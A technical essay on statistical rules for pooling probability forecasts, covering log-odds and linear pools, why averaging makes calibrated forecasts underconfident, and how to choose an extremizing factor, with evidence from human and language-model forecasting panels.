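Theorists compare pooling rules by asking whether they give consistent answers when the problem changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

Suppose two agents give an event 0.20 and 0.80, and both then read a report that is four times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen. The designer can pool the forecasts and then update the result on the report, or let each agent update and then pool. With the log-odds pool, the answer is 0.80 either way. The report adds ln 4 to each agent's log-odds, so it adds ln 4 to their average too. With the mean, pooling first gives 0.50, which the report raises to 0.80. If the agents update first, they reach 0.50 and 0.94, and the mean is only 0.72. Statisticians call a rule that gives the same answer in either order externally Bayesian. Log-odds pools have this property as long as their weights add up to 1.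 (The median of an odd number of agents has it too on yes-or-no questions, because the update leaves the agents in the same order.)

The mean does better when outcomes are merged. Suppose two agents forecast a central bank's next decision:

| | Cut | Hold | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric pool | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

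The geometric pool extends the log-odds pool to more than two outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of the agents' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In an example with the outcomes "cut", "hold" and "rise", both agents give "cut" a probability of 0.50, but the pool gives it 0.56. This happens because the agents disagree about "hold" and "rise", which lowers the geometric means for those outcomes, and rescaling then raises the probability of "cut". If the designer merges "hold" and "rise" into "no cut" before pooling, the pool gives "cut" 0.50. The arithmetic mean gives 0.50 in both cases. With several outcomes, the medians may not add up to 1.

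No sensible rule is both consistent when outcomes are merged and externally Bayesian. With three or more outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet the first condition and also give zero probability to anything every agent rules out. But a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one agent has all the weight, which means ignoring the other agents. Dietrich and List conclude in their survey that linear pooling has a procedural justification, as a fair way to reflect the group members' opinions, but not an epistemic one.

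The log-odds pool's weakness does little harm on a yes-or-no question because there are no outcomes to merge. For a question with several outcomes, the designer should fix the list of outcomes before seeing any forecasts, or pool only the probabilities of the event the user asked about.

### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

This kind of consistency doesn't guarantee calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if the forecasts sometimes differ, because the average is underconfident.

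The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated forecasts, let m be their average with weights w and 1 − w, and let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. When a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The covariance of m with Y is therefore w var(p₁) + (1 − w) var(p₂). If m were calibrated, its variance would have to equal this. But the variance of m is

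w var(p₁) + (1 − w) var(p₂) − w(1 − w) var(p₁ − p₂)

The last term makes it smaller whenever the forecasts differ. A straight line fitted to the outcomes against m therefore has a slope above 1, so the chance of the event changes by more than the average does. Averaging has pulled the forecasts too far towards the base rate.

The mean of calibrated agents' probabilities can be miscalibrated. For example, two calibrated agents might have an even prior and independent evidence, and each might always give either 0.90 or 0.10. When both give 0.90, multiplying their odds gives 9 × 9 = 81, so the right probability is 81/82, or 0.988, but the mean is 0.90. The agents agree on 82% of questions, and on each of those the mean is about 0.09 too close to 0.50. On the other 18%, the mean is 0.50, which is correct. The mean therefore has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, although each agent's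 ECE is zero.

The mean is still a better forecast than either agent's, with a Brier score of 0.061, compared with 0.090 for each agent alone and 0.055 for the correct combination. Averaging improved accuracy but damaged calibration, so a designer should check both.

Switching to the log-odds pool doesn't help here, because any average of 0.90 and 0.90 is 0.90. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* extends the criticism to means of calibrated predictions about all kinds of quantities, including sales and growth. The paper shows that a mean never uses all of the forecasters' information, however that information is distributed among them.

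Pooling the evidence itself would give the best answer. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that even the best possible function of the forecasts is usually based on much less information than the pooled evidence contains.

Gneiting and Ranjan attribute the mean's success in many fields to its tendency to spread forecasts out, which helps when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the two agents still say 0.90 or 0.10 but are right only 75% of the time. Each forecast then deserves odds of 3, and when two independent agents agree, the combined odds are 9, or a probability of exactly 0.90. The mean of two badly calibrated agents is therefore perfectly calibrated. The agents' overconfidence and the mean's underconfidence cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen here. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the second forecast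 multiplies the odds by less than 3, and the mean remains overconfident.

This also means that recalibrating every agent before averaging can leave the panel underconfident, even though each agent has improved. The pooled forecast then needs its own correction. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed passing the linear pool through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 shaped by two parameters, α and β. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, explains that α = β = 1 leaves the pool unchanged, while equal values above 1 push it away from 0.50. For example, α = β = 2 turns a pooled 0.90 into 0.97. The designer can fit the weights and the curve together on resolved questions. This correction is one form of extremizing, and how far it should go depends on how much evidence the agents share.

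### The dispute over arithmetic and geometric means

Forecasters have argued for years about whether to average probabilities or log-odds. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different situations in mind.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give a claim probabilities of 1% and 10%, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject or which expert to trust. If one expert is right and each is equally likely to be the right one, the laws of probability give the mean, 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 5.5%. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%, which does not follow from these assumptions.

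The mean is also right when agents work from mutually exclusive assumptions. Suppose one agent gives a factory a 0.90 chance of opening on time if the city grants a permit, another gives it a 0.05 chance if the city refuses, and the probability that the city grants the permit is 0.60. The factory's overall chance of opening on time is then 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56, which is a linear pool weighted by the probabilities of the two assumptions.

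The mean also has the advantage that its Brier score on any question is at least as good as the average of the members' scores. The log-odds pool can score worse than that average. With forecasts of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.001, the members' average score is 0.38 whether or not the event happens, and the mean scores 0.25 in both cases. The log-odds pool scores 0.03 if the event does not happen and 0.68 if it does. Under log loss, both rules score at least as well as the members' average.

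If all the agents have the same information but each weighs it with some random error on the log-odds scale, averaging their log-odds cancels the errors. Averaging log-odds is also the natural choice for rare events. If two agents give 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the mean of their probabilities is about 1 in 200, and it would hardly change if the second agent said 1 in a million. This is a fault only if the second agent can really tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

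Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, test the arithmetic and geometric means on a coin of unknown bias. Two observers start with the same probabilities, watch different tosses and then compare opinions. If they pool their probabilities for every complete sequence of tosses, the geometric pool gives exactly the opinion of someone who saw all the tosses. The arithmetic mean can be badly wrong. Suppose the coin is tossed twice, and one observer sees heads on the first toss while the other sees tails on the second. Only heads followed by tails is still possible, but the arithmetic mean gives that sequence a probability of one third and leaves two thirds on sequences that one observer has ruled out.

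That argument for the geometric pool is weaker than it looks. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that a rule based on harmonic means passes the same test. They also point out that anyone who knows an observer's probability for every sequence can usually work out what that observer saw and update on it directly.

The result changes when the observers pool their opinions about the coin's bias. If one saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30 in a different 100, the geometric pool is the same as the opinion of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses. It should be the same as the opinion of someone who saw 100 heads in 200. The pool is centered on the right value but gives the evidence only half the weight it should.

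If two agents pool only their probabilities that a coin's next toss will be heads, the ordinary mean works very well. Suppose they saw 60 and 80 heads, each in 100 separate tosses, and both began by treating every bias as equally likely. Their forecasts are 0.598 and 0.794, which average 0.696, while someone who saw all 200 tosses would give 0.698. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem still applies, but the mean's distance from 0.5 is only about 1% too small.

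Like the two agents who both said 0.90, the agents in the coin example have separate evidence, but here the right answer lies between their forecasts because each set of tosses helps to estimate the same underlying rate. If two agents both say 0.90 because each has counted 90 successes in 100 similar past cases, the combined forecast should also be about 0.90. It could be as high as 0.988 if their forecasts came instead from separate clues about this particular case. A forecasting panel that relies mainly on base rates therefore has less reason to go beyond the mean than one whose agents each find different facts.

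### Two tests on language models

Peng and colleagues compared the rules on ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts before the answers are known. They used 70 forecasters, each a language model with a particular prompt and set of information, and arranged them in 16 overlapping groups. The members of each group had answered at least 1,000 of the same yes-or-no questions. In each group, they used the model with the best Brier score as the baseline and formed every possible pair from the other models, 1,121 pairs in all. They learned the weights on half the questions and scored the pairs on the other half.

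| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the benchmark (Brier) | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark (Brier) | Pairs that matched or beat both their members (Brier) | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% | 69% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% | 26% |
| Mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% | 24% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% | 28% |

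The two equal-weight rules performed about equally well, and learning the weights helped more than switching between them. The learned linear pool had a lower Brier score than the mean for 85% of pairs, and the learned log-odds pool did better than its equal-weight version for 77%. Four other fixed rules, designed to limit the damage when the overlap in the agents' information is unknown, did no better than the plain averages, with 3–4% of pairs reaching the benchmark.

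The researchers call the comparison retrospective because they used the test scores to choose both the benchmark and the models eligible for the pairs. They found a successful pair in 11 groups, but a designer would have to pick a pair before seeing the results. The share of all pairs that succeeded, 28%, is therefore a better guide to what a designer could expect. The main test also split the items at random, so closely related items could appear in both halves. This makes learned weights look somewhat more dependable than they would be on future questions.

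The learned linear pool's big lead may be weak evidence for choosing between arithmetic and geometric means, because Peng and colleagues did not require the weights to add up to 1. In one group of nine older models, the linear pool beat the log-odds pool on all 28 pairs. The best linear pair gave a weight of 0.45 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 to Mistral Large. If both models give 0.90, that pool gives 0.61, and it can never go above 0.68. Weights like these correct models that give "yes" too much probability. The learned log-odds pool couldn't make that correction because it had no intercept, so two forecasts of 0.50 always produce 0.50.

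To test whether rescaling alone could explain the gains, the researchers recalibrated each weaker model with Platt scaling, which does include an intercept. The best recalibrated model matched the best linear pair in only 2 of the 16 groups. Combining models therefore seems to add something beyond rescaling, although the comparison favours the pairs because there are more of them to choose from. A group of 18 models, for example, offers 136 pairs but only 17 recalibrated single models.

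Larger panels did little better. With the learned linear pool, at least one combination of two models matched or beat the benchmark in 11 groups, compared with 12 groups for three models and 11 for four or five. With the learned log-odds pool, the count rose from 8 groups with two models to 11 with three, and stayed at 11 with four and five. This is consistent with the high correlation between models' errors, which keeps the effective number of agents low.

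In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the web. Douven trained two rules for combining the probabilities, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on the 160 older questions. The test used the other 94, which resolved after every model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers.

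| Rule | Brier score on the 94 test questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log-odds pool did worse than the median. Among the ten larger, cloud-based models, it scored 0.360, compared with 0.312 for the mean. One would expect this from models that are often confident and wrong, because the log-odds pool gives extreme forecasts the most influence.

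Answering 0.50 to every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25. Only the logistic regression did better, and only slightly. The mean was overconfident, and with an AUROC of 0.498 it ranked the questions about as well as guessing would. The learned rules reached 0.633 and 0.657, so they extracted some information from the models. But much of the improvement in Brier score probably came from making the forecasts less extreme.

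The logistic regression's advantage was also uneven. It beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, and its gain came mostly from large wins on some of those. The neural network beat the mean on 62.

In Douven's analysis of the weights, models with large weights tended to be those whose errors were least correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48). Weight had almost no relation to individual accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the panel's probability. A negative weight can be useful if a model is reliably wrong in a way that reveals something about the others. But it can also be an accident of a small sample, and it may stop working as soon as the developer updates the model.

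Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts and scores 0.243. The formula can only produce probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, so part of its success comes from never producing a confident forecast. The search for it also used 48 of the test questions, so the score is not a fully independent test.

Both studies found that learned weights can beat fixed rules for combining language models' forecasts. Neither shows whether the arithmetic or the geometric mean is better, because the equal-weight versions of the two means performed almost equally in one study and the models' forecasts added so little information in the other.

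### When there are too few questions to learn weights

Every weight the designer learns adds some error, because the designer can only estimate it roughly from a limited set of questions. A rule of thumb from least-squares regression is that learning k free weights from N questions raises the squared error by about k/N. Learning the weights is worthwhile only if better weights would reduce the error by more than that.

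If two agents have Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.20 and an error correlation of 0.6, equal weights give a combined score of about 0.139. The best possible weights, 0.68 and 0.32, give 0.135, an improvement of 3%. Only one weight has to be estimated, because the two must add up to 1. Estimating it from 30 resolved questions worsens the score by about 3%, which cancels the gain. With 300 questions, the estimation error cancels only about a tenth of the gain.

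Weights reduce the error more when they also correct a strong lean towards "yes", as they did for Peng and colleagues' older models. Those weights were fitted to 500 to 1,500 items for each pair. Douven had only about 11 questions per weight, and the answers to some of them were probably in some models' training data, so the weights partly reflect how much each model had memorized. Douven recommends using at least 200 to 300 uncontaminated questions in future work. Even 300 may be too few for fifteen agents, since by the rule of thumb the weights would have to reduce the error by 5% before they gave any net benefit. Ten questions about the same election also provide much less information than ten unrelated ones.

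With fewer than about 100 resolved questions, a panel of more than two or three agents will usually do better with equal weights than with learned ones. The designer can still prevent near-copies from dominating by first averaging the forecasts of agents built on the same model, then averaging across models. With a few hundred questions, it makes sense to learn one weight per model family and pull the weights towards equality. Standard regression software pulls them towards zero instead, which makes the panel's forecast too close to a constant.

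For a panel without a usable track record, the mean is the safer starting point when the agents' probabilities haven't been recalibrated, because one overconfident agent can distort it only so much. The log-odds pool, with caps, becomes more attractive once recalibration has made extreme forecasts trustworthy. The median is best reserved for systems where agents often misread questions or return garbled numbers. Because the first-round forecasts are saved, the designer can run all three rules side by side with almost no extra effort until there are enough outcomes to compare them.

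## Deciding how far to sharpen the pooled probability

With equal weights, the mean, the median and the log-odds pool all give a number between the agents' lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer can lie outside that range. If three agents start from an even prior, hold separate evidence and forecast 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the correct pooled probability is 0.988. Extremizing is meant to correct for this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor, d. If d is 1.5, a pooled 0.80 becomes 0.89 and a pooled 0.20 becomes 0.11. If d is 0.5, the same forecasts become 0.67 and 0.33. This is Platt scaling without an intercept, applied to the panel's forecast instead of one agent's.

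Too large a factor makes the forecast worse. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast helps only if such events happen more often than the midpoint between the old and new values. Raising 0.80 to 0.89 therefore helps only if events that the panel rates at 0.80 happen more than 84% of the time.

### Noise and missing information

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 0.50.

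Averaging probabilities can pull the result toward 0.5, partly because random errors have less room on the side nearer 0 or 1. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.90, and two agents err by 1.5 in opposite directions on the log-odds scale. They report 0.976 and 0.667, which average 0.82. The upward error adds only 0.08 because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the downward error subtracts 0.23. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.90, as would taking the median of a large panel with symmetric errors.

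The other reason is that each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. Suppose five agents start from an even prior and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 0.60. Each agent is right to stop at 0.60, because it doesn't know what the others have found. But the five clues together give odds of 1.5⁵ = 7.6, or a probability of 0.88. The mean, the median and the log-odds pool all give 0.60, so switching among them doesn't help.

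Baron and colleagues note that the median can help separate the two effects, because noise pulls the mean, but not the median, towards 0.50. If a panel's mean needs a much larger sharpening factor than its median, noise is probably a large part of the problem. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise and does little to combine what different forecasters know.

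### The logit model and the Good Judgment Project

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, turned extremizing into a formula with one adjustable number. In a model of this kind, each expert's stated log-odds are a fixed fraction, 1/d, of the log-odds that the full evidence justifies, plus random error. Averaging the experts' log-odds removes most of the error, and multiplying by d undoes the shrinkage:

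pooled log-odds = d × (mean of the experts' log-odds)

The formula did better than several widely used methods at combining more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. It has only one parameter, so it is hard to overfit, but those data still left the best factor very uncertain, with an interval from 1.16 to 3.92.

The Good Judgment Project, a university team, produced the best forecasts two years in a row in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Its best algorithm weighted some forecasters more than others, discounted old forecasts and extremized the result (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

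The project's individual forecasters were somewhat overconfident. When they forecast 100% early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Their combined forecast can still need sharpening, because someone can overrate their own evidence while knowing only a small part of what the crowd knows. Suppose correcting overconfidence requires multiplying each person's log-odds by 0.8, and accounting for the crowd's separate information requires multiplying by 2. The pooled log-odds should then be multiplied by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

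Some of the project's forecasters worked alone, while others worked in teams whose members shared news articles and reasons. A team member's forecast already includes much of what the teammates know, and a large extremizing factor would count that information again. Pooled forecasts from teams should therefore need less extremizing than those from people who work alone.

### Deriving the factor from the correlation between agents

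How much less depends on how far the agents' evidence overlaps. For an idealized panel, the factor has an exact formula.

Suppose each of n agents sees a signal x, a number drawn from a normal distribution. Its mean is m if the event is going to happen and −m if it is not, and its variance is s² either way. With an even prior, Bayes' rule gives the agent log-odds of

2mx ÷ s²

Suppose also that, once the outcome is fixed, every pair of signals has correlation r. Because the agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, the average signal contains everything the panel knows about the event. Its mean is still m or −m, but its variance is s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n, by the same calculation that gave the effective number of agents. Putting the average signal and its smaller variance into Bayes' rule gives

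pooled log-odds = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) × (mean of the agents' log-odds)

The sharpening factor has the same form as the effective number of agents. If a panel's evidence is worth that of 1.4 independent agents, its mean log-odds should be multiplied by 1.4.

For the three agents that gave 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the mean log-odds are 1.477:

- If r = 1, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 0.81.
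- If r = 0.6, the factor is 3 ÷ 2.2 = 1.36 and the probability is 0.88.
- If r = 0, the factor is 3 and the probability is 0.988.

In the model, agents with r = 1 would all report the same number, so 0.81 is a limiting case. Sharing information could also change the factor considerably. For twelve forecasters, the formula gives a factor of 2.8 if r is 0.3 and only 1.4 if r is 0.7.

The r in this formula is the correlation between the agents' log-odds among questions with the same outcome. To estimate it, the designer can divide the resolved questions into events that happened and events that did not, correlate the agents' log-odds within each group, and average the two results. The correlation between forecast errors is the wrong measure because it also includes luck in the outcome. For example, suppose two calibrated agents have an even prior and independent evidence, and each always says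 0.90 or 0.10. The correlation between their errors is 0.36 even though their evidence doesn't overlap, and using 0.36 for r would give a factor of 1.47 instead of the correct 2.

Even then, the formula is only a guide. Real agents differ in accuracy, some pairs overlap more than others, and few agents are perfectly calibrated. If every agent's log-odds need to be multiplied by a to be calibrated, the panel's factor becomes

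d = a × n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

A fitted factor therefore mixes two things, how well calibrated the agents are and how much separate evidence they hold.

### When the base rate is not 50%

Multiplying log-odds by d pushes a forecast away from 0.50, which makes sense only if the agents would have said 0.50 before they looked at any evidence. For any other starting point, the designer should sharpen the distance from the base rate. If b is the log-odds of the base rate and L is the mean of the agents' log-odds,

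pooled log-odds = b + d × (L − b)

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% is more extreme there than one of 30% because it is farther from the 10% base rate, although it is closer to 50%. Extremizing away from 0.50 and extremizing away from the base rate can therefore move a forecast in opposite directions. With a factor of 1.73, a pooled forecast of 0.30 for rain falls to 0.19 if extremized away from 0.50, but rises to 0.54 if extremized away from 0.10. For forecasts of real-valued quantities, Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise move a weighted average away from the overall mean.

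For the three agents, the base rate can matter more than the correlation:

| Base rate | r = 1 | r = 0.6 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.988 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

With a base rate of 0.90, sharpening lowers the forecast, because the agents have on balance found evidence against the event.

The right base rate is often unclear. A forecast of whether a company will go bankrupt could start from the bankruptcy rate among all companies or among companies with as much debt. The best choice is the rate closest to the probability the agents would have given before finding their separate evidence. If no class fits well, a smaller sharpening factor limits the error that a poor base rate can cause.

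### A factor for the worst case

A designer can't estimate r without resolved questions. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for a factor that would perform acceptably no matter how the experts' information overlapped.

They compared each pooling rule with an ideal forecaster who knows everything the experts know. A rule's score is how much it reduces squared error relative to the prior, as a share of the ideal forecaster's reduction. They then looked for the rule with the highest guaranteed score.

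Without some restriction, no rule can guarantee anything useful. Suppose two experts each see a private coin toss, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each expert can only say 0.50, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden ruled out such cases by assuming, roughly, that each further piece of information is worth less to someone who already has more. Under that assumption, these are the guaranteed scores:

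| Experts | One expert at random | Mean | Extremized mean | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 1.53 |

For k experts, the extremizing factor is k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) ÷ (k² − k − 1), which approaches √3, about 1.73, as k grows. Calculating the extremized mean requires knowing the prior, and without the prior no rule can do much better than the plain mean.

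The theorem applies to the average probability, not the average log-odds. Multiplying the average's distance from 0.50 by 1.73 would turn any average above 0.79 into a number greater than 1. In practice, forecasters usually apply the factor to log-odds, where it can't produce an impossible probability but the guarantee no longer holds. Used that way, the worst-case factor is close to what the correlation formula gives when r is between 0.55 and 0.58, which amounts to assuming that the agents' evidence overlaps by a little more than half.

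Neyman and Roughgarden also show how much improvement a fixed factor can sacrifice. In one example, the experts' signals are either entirely independent or identical, and the person pooling them doesn't know which. With ten experts, a factor of 10 achieves the full possible improvement if the signals are independent, and a factor of 1 does if they are identical. The best single compromise is about 1.8, which achieves only a third of the possible improvement in each case.

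### The test on Metaculus, and the case against a fixed factor

The worst-case factor did well on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All the rules below gave more weight to recent forecasts:

| Rule | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds, best fixed factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
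| Log-odds, worst-case factor, away from 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds, worst-case factor, away from 0.36 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The worst-case factor, chosen without looking at the data, did as well as the best factor in hindsight. Measuring from the base rate added a further gain of about the same size. That gain is slightly overstated, because the base rate of 0.36 came from the same questions. A forecaster at the time would have had to use the share of earlier questions that had resolved "yes", which was mostly between 0.28 and 0.37.

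Such a result may not be reliable for later forecasts, because a crowd's calibration changes. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. A factor fitted to the early years would have sharpened the later forecasts too much. Regular refitting did not clearly solve the problem. When the factor was fitted to the latest 100 questions, the sharpened forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the plain median and log-odds mean over the most recent 200 or so questions.

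Some factor will improve any set of past forecasts in hindsight, unless the set needs no correction, so the improvement alone is no evidence that the next set needs the same factor. Metaculus forecasters can also often see the community's forecast before giving their own, which weakens the argument that each holds separate information.

### What sharpening added in the AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* gives the most detailed account of extremizing in a panel of language-model agents. It describes a forecasting system built by Bridgewater AIA Labs. For each question, the system runs ten agents on the same model, by default OpenAI's o3. Each agent searches the news on its own and gives a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it,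 and otherwise uses the mean of the ten. Finally, the system extremizes the result by multiplying its log-odds by √3.

The developers chose ten agents after drawing panels of different sizes from 50 forecasts per question. Accuracy improved sharply from one forecast to five and a little more by fifteen. They then compared ways of combining ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench:

| Method | Brier score |
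|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Full system, including the factor of √3 | 0.1076 |

The three kinds of average were almost equally good. Asking a model to weigh the ten forecasts without new searches did worse than averaging them, and the developers noticed that it gave too much attention to outliers. (The supervisor comparison put a single agent at 0.1199, not 0.1182, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 don't mean much.)

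Sharpening helped more than the supervisor did. It improved the score by 0.0049 to 0.0064, depending on whether it was applied to the supervisor's forecasts or the plain mean. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 0.20 and 0.40 or between 0.60 and 0.80, because sharpening hardly changes probabilities near 0.50, and forecasts near 0 or 1 have little room to improve. Letting agents direct their own searches helped even more, improving the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140 before any supervision or sharpening.

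The developers also compared the fixed factor with corrections learned from data:

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Fixed factor of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1134 |

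Isotonic regression fits a rising step-shaped curve instead of one or two numbers. In the fits on the same benchmark, each question's correction was fitted on all the other questions. Platt scaling lost about half its benefit when the training questions came from outside the benchmark, which supports the objection that a sharpening factor may not carry over to new topics. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, did worse than Platt scaling in both cases.

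The full system scored 0.1076, slightly better than the 0.1110 scored by superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, but the difference could easily be chance. Sharpening would also have improved the superforecasters' pooled forecasts, with a best factor of 1.72 in hindsight, and the system still scored better than they did. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. A combination of the two that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106.

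The best factor for the system in hindsight was 2.27, which is surprisingly large for ten runs of one model. If the correlation between runs were 0.8, the formula would give a factor of only 1.22. The agents' separate searches may have lowered the correlation, but much of the factor probably corrected for hedging towards 0.50, a habit the developers found in their models. In one case, o3 worked out that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving the period in question, then gave 97% to allow for unlikely surprises. The developers suspect that training on human feedback causes this habit.

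If hedging explains most of the benefit, the √3 factor shouldn't be reused for other panels. It made the ensemble in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* slightly worse, and it would make a panel of overconfident models much worse.

### When the right factor is below 1

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* calls the opposite of sharpening anti-extremizing. The simplest reason to use it is that the agents are overconfident. For example, three agents with a correlation of 0.6 would normally have a sharpening factor of 1.36. If recalibration would multiply each agent's log-odds by 0.6, the combined factor is 0.6 × 1.36 = 0.82, and a pooled 0.90 should fall to 0.86. Douven's fifteen models are a more extreme example, because almost any sharpening would have made their average forecast worse.

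Copied evidence can cause overconfidence too. Suppose an agent reads three articles that all repeat one news agency's report, and the report alone justifies odds of 2, or a probability of 0.67. An agent that counts the report three times reaches odds of 8, or 0.89. If every agent in the panel does this, the pooled probability is also 0.89, and a factor of one third would bring it back to 0.67.

Even when agents weigh their evidence correctly, their pooled forecast can need a factor below 1 if they share a strong piece of evidence. Suppose three agents all read a report that justifies odds of 19, or a probability of 0.95. Each then finds a separate clue that halves the odds, and so reports odds of 9.5, or 0.905. Together, the three clues would reduce the odds to 2.4, or a probability of 0.70. A system that received only the three forecasts of 0.905 and sharpened them would raise the probability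 when it should lower it. The system should measure each agent's movement from 0.95, where the shared report left them, and all three agents moved down from there.

Forecasts made after a discussion also need a smaller factor. If the three agents in the running example explained all their evidence to one another, each should end at 0.988. The right factor would then be 1, or lower if the discussion had also made the agents overconfident. Applying the factor of 3 that suited their first-round forecasts would raise the odds from 84 to about 590,000. A system that saves forecasts from before and after the discussion should fit a separate factor to each set.

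### Fitting the factor on resolved questions

The designer should recalibrate the agents first if there are enough resolved questions, though the panel will still need its own sharpening factor afterwards. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared several orders of recalibrating and averaging human forecasts. The best of the simpler models recalibrated each judgment and then averaged the log-odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems.

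The next step is to put the questions in order of date and set aside the most recent third or so for testing. Questions about the same event should stay on the same side of the split. On the older questions, the designer calculates the base rate and the mean log-odds of the first-round forecasts, then finds the d that minimizes log loss in

pooled log-odds = b + d × (L − b)

This is logistic regression with b held fixed and no intercept. As a rough check, suppose the base rate is 0.50 and the panel gave about 0.70 to 200 events, of which 160 happened. The log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39 and those of 0.70 are 0.85, so the factor estimated from these questions alone is 1.39/0.85, or about 1.6. With several hundred questions, the designer can also fit an intercept, which corrects any overall lean towards "yes" or "no".

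Small samples give poor estimates of the sharpening factor. If every pooled forecast is 0.18 or 0.82 and the true factor is 1, a fit on 30 questions has a standard error of about 0.31. The standard error falls to 0.17 with 100 questions and 0.09 with 400. A fitted factor of 1.4 from 30 questions is therefore weak evidence that the panel needs sharpening.

The designer can allow for this by pulling the estimate towards 1, more strongly when the sample is small. Suppose the fit gives 1.6 with a standard error of 0.3, and experience with similar panels suggests that the right factor is usually within about 0.3 of 1. The two sources then deserve equal weight, which gives a factor of 1.3. Each topic can likewise have its own factor, pulled towards the overall one until the topic has enough questions to support a different value. With no resolved questions, 1 is the safer default for agents whose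 calibration is unknown. A factor of √3 is reasonable only if there is good reason to think that the agents hedge or hold a lot of separate evidence.

The designer should compare the sharpened forecasts with the same pool at d = 1 on the recent questions they set aside, using both the Brier score and log loss. A factor of 1.73 turns a pooled 0.99 into 0.9997, so limits on extreme forecasts should apply after sharpening as well as before. The designer can bootstrap the test questions, keeping related ones together, to see whether any improvement could be due to chance. If it could, the factor should stay at or close to 1.

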